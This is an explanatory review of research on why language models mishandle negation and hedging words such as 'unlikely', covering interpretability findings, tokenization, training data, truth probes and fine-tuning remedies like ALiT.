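Language models usually register the word "not". They get negated sentences wrong mostly because its effect is too weak to displace the answer the other words suggest. This is the best-supported explanation of errors with plain negation, but the researchers who looked inside models tested only "not" and a few close equivalents. Applying their findings to expressions of doubt such as "unlikely" is therefore an extrapolation.

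A weak signal also doesn't explain why models sometimes exaggerate doubt. After "It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights", a model that answers "women's rights" has ignored the doubt, which a weak signal does explain, but a model that concludes that they didn't has exaggerated it. Fixing the first mistake could make the second more common.

### Shared words and familiar associations

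The question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" shares most of its words with the text, so a model could find an answer by matching those words and ignoring the ones around them. Word matching would produce GPT-3.5's usual mistake, which is to answer as if the sentence were affirmative.

But word matching can't explain why some expressions cause more mistakes than others. "Did not fight" and "It is unlikely that" leave nearly the same overlap with the question, yet LLaMA 2 did well with "not" and badly with "unlikely". Word matching also can't explain why adding "They believe" made some GPT-3.5 models more likely to accept a conclusion in the 2023 test.

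Word association is a more promising explanation because it doesn't require the answer to appear in the text. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and saw completions such as "bird". In ordinary text, "fly" is associated with "bird" whether or not "cannot" comes before it.

Each of their 162 questions had four phrasings and two possible answers, one right with the negation and one right without it. A model passed if it gave the right answer the higher score. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often adding the negation shifted the gap between the two scores in the right direction. If "frog" scores five points higher than "horse" without "not" and one point higher with it, the model has responded to "not" but still scores the wrong answer higher.

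| Model | Right without negation | Right with negation | Scores moved the right way | Right with negation, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

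The models responded to the negation almost every time but got only about half of the negated prompts right. To find out what was overriding the negation, Zhou and colleagues restricted the attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the heads attend only to the first word and the current one, which in effect switched them off. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. These gains are slightly overstated, because they come from whichever starting layer worked best on the same questions, but they are hard to explain unless some of the late heads were promoting wrong answers.

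In snapshots of OLMo 2 taken during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then recovered to about half, although the model was already sensitive to negation by then. The model seems to ignore "not" because its associations grew faster than its response to the word.

Flying is just as strongly associated with birds in the prompt "An animal that is unlikely to fly is a", so this explanation could also apply to doubt. It doesn't predict how much "unlikely" would reduce a model's tendency to answer "bird".

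### How "not" changes an answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, published by Jongwook Yoon and colleagues in October 2026, tested eight models by adding "not" to questions. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city would be a correct answer. The models repeated their original answer, now wrong, in 37 to 71 percent of the cases they had first got right. The figure was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

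Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Someone who is sure that Madrid is Spain's capital should find it easier to name a city that isn't, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably use the original answer to work out what to exclude. But the questions are odd, and there are no human answers for comparison. A model that treats "not" as a mistake and answers the question without it would also repeat its original answer, especially when it is confident in that answer.

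The researchers used activation patching to see what happens inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for every word at every layer. To patch activations, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If copying certain activations from the question without "not" into the run with "not" changes the answer back to "Madrid", the activations they replaced carried the effect of "not".

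The measure is how far the copied activations move the model back towards its original preference:

shift = (g(negated) − g(patched)) / (g(negated) − g(original))

Here g is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. Suppose g is 2 for the negated question and −6 for the original one. If the patch lowers g to 0 on the negated question, it moves g 2/8, or 25 percent, of the way back to its value for the original question.

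In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the negation first affected the words that name the kind of answer, here "the capital of" (a 15 percent shift). Some layers later, those words affected the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer (a 22 percent shift). The direct effect of "not" on that position was a shift of only 1 percent.

At the last position, negation changed the activations in much the same way whatever the question was. The average cosine similarity between an individual change and the mean change reached 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yoon and colleagues then subtracted this shared direction from the activations on questions where Gemma had successfully changed its answer. The original answer came back in 42 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent without the subtraction. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, where the rate rose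 from 1 to 12 percent. Llama 3.1 8B showed no effect at the layer chosen for this comparison, although earlier layers worked better. A single direction for "not" therefore describes some models better than others.

Further on, attention heads that look up the original answer attend less to "Spain", which reduces support for "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small group of neurons, the units that process information at each position, increases support for particular candidates such as "Paris".

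These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was. That causes no error when the question is about Spain, but in "What is not the capital of France?" the promoted candidate may be the answer the model has to avoid. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their most common reply to negated questions.

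The same process occurred when Gemma failed, but more weakly. In successful cases, one important head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent. In failures, it fell from 38 to 17 percent. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the head and neuron changes in failed cases, Gemma still repeated itself 58 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent when they altered randomly chosen components. A weak signal is therefore only part of the cause.

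The link with confidence is less well explained. If models failed because they looked up the original answer more strongly, the attention heads that look it up should have given it more support when the models failed. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in the four models they checked, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was significantly lower in the failed cases.

Zhou and colleagues argue instead that the middle layers mainly build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and only secondarily suppress the original concept. For over 80 percent of their items, an AI annotator found a word related to the negated phrase among the ten most promoted words in at least one layer. It found suppressed words related to the original concept for just over 30 percent. The comparison may be biased towards their view, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than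 "in Asia".

Yoon and colleagues' results point more towards suppression. When they doubled the changes in Gemma's selected neurons, the original answer typically became almost 4,000 times less probable and the alternative about three times less probable. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since "not a gas" has natural opposites, unlike "not the capital of Spain". One team attributes the failures to shortcuts and the other to a weak correction. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because whether a correction is strong enough depends on what it has to overcome.

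Neither process is quite what "unlikely" requires, because a reader should still treat the claim as possible but less probable, not replace it with something else. Partial suppression might achieve that. But Yoon and colleagues tested only "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", so nobody knows whether "unlikely" produces a weaker version of the same signal, a different signal or hardly any.

### The "un-" in "unlikely"

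The signal could also be weak because the model doesn't receive the prefix as a separate unit. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It relies on statistics about which letters occur together, so it may cut a word in the wrong place. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) give the example of "anticlinal", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "antic", "l" and "inal". They checked about 2,000 English words with negative prefixes or suffixes, and even the best tokenizer kept the affix as a separate token only about three quarters of the time.

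Whether a word was cut correctly turned out to matter little. Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between cutting a word correctly and classifying it correctly. Given instructions and two examples, GPT-4 usually recognised which words contained a negation. Only 17 percent of its 235 mistakes involved ordinary cases such as "immortal". More than half involved words that many people wouldn't call negations, such as "downstairs" and "underpay".

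The models did worse on invented words, often missing the negation in nonsense adjectives with a negative affix, such as "dis-roagly", even though the tokenizers kept the affix intact. Many of these affixes were ambiguous, but the result suggests that models rely heavily on knowing the whole word. That should help with "unlikely", which is common enough for a tokenizer to keep whole.

Bad tokenization of the prefix is therefore a poor explanation for errors with "unlikely", at least for the larger models. But the test measured only whether models could recognize a word as negative, so a model could pass it and still treat "unlikely" as "not".

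### What training text teaches

Negation may be too rare in the examples models learn from. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, searched the hypotheses of two NLI datasets for common markers such as "not", "no" and "nobody". These markers appeared in 4.3 percent of 20,000 rows from SNLI and 1.9 percent of 10,000 rows from FEVER-NLI, which consists mostly of factual statements from Wikipedia.

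These datasets cover only one task, though, and models learn most of their language from ordinary text, where negation is common. Scarcity also doesn't easily explain why larger models tended to handle negation better in the same study, since negation presumably isn't more frequent in their training text.

When Vrabcová and colleagues built new pairs with and without negation, they left out every example labelled neutral, because adding "not" doesn't affect all such examples in the same way. That is reasonable for a test of "not", but neutral is the right label for "unlikely" under the strict definition of entailment. Training on pairs like these would give a model more practice in choosing between true and false, without any examples where the text doesn't settle the answer.

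The examples may also mislead models even where they are plentiful. Singh, Goel and colleagues point out in *Probing Negation in Language Models* that "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both occur in training text, because they may be about different boys. A model that learns by predicting words could therefore learn that "America" fits equally well after "was born in" and "was not born in". The negation rules out a completion only when both sentences are clearly about the same person.

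This hypothesis applies even more strongly to "unlikely". "It is unlikely that the company will be sold" and "The company was sold" can both be true of the same company, so a model cannot learn what the word means from any single text. It has to learn from how often things described as unlikely happen, or from continuations such as "but they may have".

A different problem arises when the warning is in the training documents. *Negation Neglect*, a study from May 2026, reports that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on documents that flagged their own claims as false raised its belief in those claims from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. The same model understood the flags when the documents were in its prompt, so it could read the negation without learning from it.

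This may affect what a model treats as true after training, but it can't explain why a model answers "women's rights" when the doubtful sentence is in its prompt. News reports and scientific papers contain many claims that their writers call unlikely, and if "false" doesn't stop a model from learning a claim, "unlikely" probably doesn't either. One could test this by training copies of a model on the same documents with different flags, such as "false", "unlikely" and "has a 5 percent chance". If the copies learned the flags properly, their estimates should be near 0, 20 and 5 percent.

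### Whether models represent truth, polarity and certainty separately

The remaining explanation is that models have no internal measure of how strongly to believe a claim, so they can only accept or reject it. Researchers look for such measures by training simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. If a probe can separate true sentences from false ones, the activations contain information about truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, which means that a probe can detect it along a single direction.

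But these probes often failed on negated statements. Singh and colleagues trained one on RoBERTa, a model from 2019, using affirmative statements such as "Germany is a member of NATO". It classified 78 percent of new affirmative statements correctly but only 26 percent of negated ones, far below chance. It evidently detected whether Germany and NATO belong together, regardless of "not". A separate probe detected "not" with 98 percent accuracy.

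RoBERTa therefore had both pieces of information without having combined them. The combination is simple to state:

| Is the claim without "not" true? | Does the sentence contain "not"? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

A linear probe given only the two separate facts can classify at most three of these four cases correctly, or 75 percent. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on both affirmative and negated statements, and its accuracy was about 67 percent. A more flexible probe reached 85 percent because it could combine the two facts.

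Newer models do combine the two, but only after several layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" labelled nearly all true negated sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained in the same way labelled them correctly. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, compared with only 10 percent for a direction that doesn't reverse. By layer 12 the two shares were equal, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more.

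This helps to settle an earlier disagreement about whether the fault lay in the probes or the models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the model matters more than the probe, and according to Poulis and colleagues it found that probes generalised well across simple logical changes. The layer evidently matters too, since the same model can seem to ignore "not" at one layer and respect it at another.

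All these probes sort sentences into true and false, so they can't represent doubt. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category. Writing K for what a model has learned, they classify a statement p as follows:

- **True:** P(p | K) reaches a threshold.
- **False:** P(not-p | K) reaches a threshold.
- **Neither:** both probabilities are below their thresholds.

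One study of 16 open models found a signal for "neither" that differed from the signals for true and false. Its examples used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The same signal could appear for any sentence about the Zogloxians, because the model has no information about them beyond the text. It could therefore be present whether the text says that they fought or that they are unlikely to have fought, so finding it would not show that the model had registered the doubt.

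The three categories also don't include "probably not". If p has a 20 percent chance of being true, not-p has an 80 percent chance, so p counts as false when the threshold is 75 percent and as neither when it is 90 percent.

Research on the plausibility of events comes closer to degrees of belief. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the models' activations and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this was at least as accurate as comparing the probabilities the models gave the sentences.

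The contrast between improbable and impossible emerged last as models grew and as training went on. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found a similar delay in the word probabilities of OLMo 7B. These findings may not apply to the words "unlikely" and "impossible", because a speaker can doubt that an ordinary event happened, as in "It is unlikely that she chilled the drink with ice." Testing ordinary and strange events with both "likely" and "unlikely" would show whether a model's activations follow the speaker's doubt or only the model's estimate of how ordinary the event is.

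The most direct test might adapt an experiment from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told models that a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", was correct or incorrect. They then used a probe to measure how far the model treated "The children are wet" as true. The premises generally influenced the result, but irrelevant premises often did too. The adapted test would call the description "unlikely to be correct", and the probe's estimate should then fall between those for "correct" and "incorrect".

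*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a language model's probabilities can't work as coherent degrees of belief. Coherent degrees of belief in a statement and its negation add up to 1. But a model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, including many that are neither the statement nor its negation, so the probabilities of these two always add up to less than 1. The arithmetic is correct, but these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a sentence, not how likely it takes the sentence to be true. A model could still have coherent beliefs, just as a person who is more likely to say "hello" than to mention the weather can have coherent beliefs about rain.

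The evidence doesn't show that models completely lack graded belief. They carry information about truth and plausibility, and when asked, they translate "unlikely" into about 20 percent. But no one has tested whether reading the word in a text changes a model's own estimate by the right amount.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Better prompts reduced the errors in the reading tests without removing them. Training can go further. Yoon and colleagues' method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the change that "not" already causes. A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and ALiT computes a target for each one:

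target = original + β × (negated − original)

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. ALiT uses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, at which another answer leads the original answer by as much as the original had led the second-place answer.

Confident answers get a stronger correction. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and the runner-up, "Paris", scores 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. The target for "Madrid" is 10 − 2β and the target for "Paris" is 6 + β. "Paris" has to lead by 4, so β is 8/3. If the model's original answer had been less confident, with "Madrid" at 7 and "Paris" at 6, the same changes would already put "Paris" ahead by 2. The required lead would be only 1, so β would stay at 1.

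The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of their six question sets and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the alternative over the original. The table shows the results on the other five question sets. Variety is the share of answers other than the most frequent one.

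| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

All four methods made the model change its answer much more often, and none did much harm to its general ability. But nearly half of the new answers after unlikelihood training and DPO were of the wrong kind, and supervised fine-tuning left the model repeating a few stock replies. When the most frequent reply was also the answer to avoid, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of change from 34 to 19 percent. ALiT raised it to 40 percent, but the model still failed to change its answer in most of these hardest cases.

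A model can also learn to change its answers without changing how it represents truth. Singh and colleagues probed BERTNOT, a version of BERT that had been trained on negated sentences with an unlikelihood objective. A probe trained on affirmative statements correctly classified 75 percent of new affirmative statements but only 19 percent of negated ones, similar to the results for RoBERTa.

For "unlikely", the main risk is overcorrection. These methods reward a model for abandoning its original answer, so applying them unchanged would teach it that "unlikely" means "not". A better target would depend on the word. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question about p, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 3 without any doubt and 1 after "unlikely". If "unlikely" should mean a 20 percent chance of "yes", and those are the only two answers, the difference should be about −1.4. Multiplying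 the drop of 2 by β gives 3 − 2β = −1.4, so β is 2.2. A larger β would push the answer closer to a flat "no". Someone would still have to choose the probability that "unlikely" stands for, and people differ on that.

Switching off late attention needs no training, but it requires access to the model's internals, and about a third of the answers to Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts were still wrong. The disabled heads may also be useful for other tasks.

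Asher and Bhar handle negation outside the model. The model estimates the probability of the affirmative claim, and their system computes the probability of the negated claim as 1 minus that estimate. The model therefore doesn't need negated training examples, which are scarce. Asher and Bhar report accuracy gains of 13 and 91 percent on two NLI datasets. However, the system has to identify each negation and its scope correctly before it can apply the rule.

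The same idea could handle "unlikely" by replacing the subtraction with a probability threshold. The system could then use its existing estimate of p to decide whether to accept a sentence with "unlikely". When the sentence comes from a trusted source and the system has no other information about p, it has to reason in the other direction and lower its estimate of p below the threshold, but not to zero.
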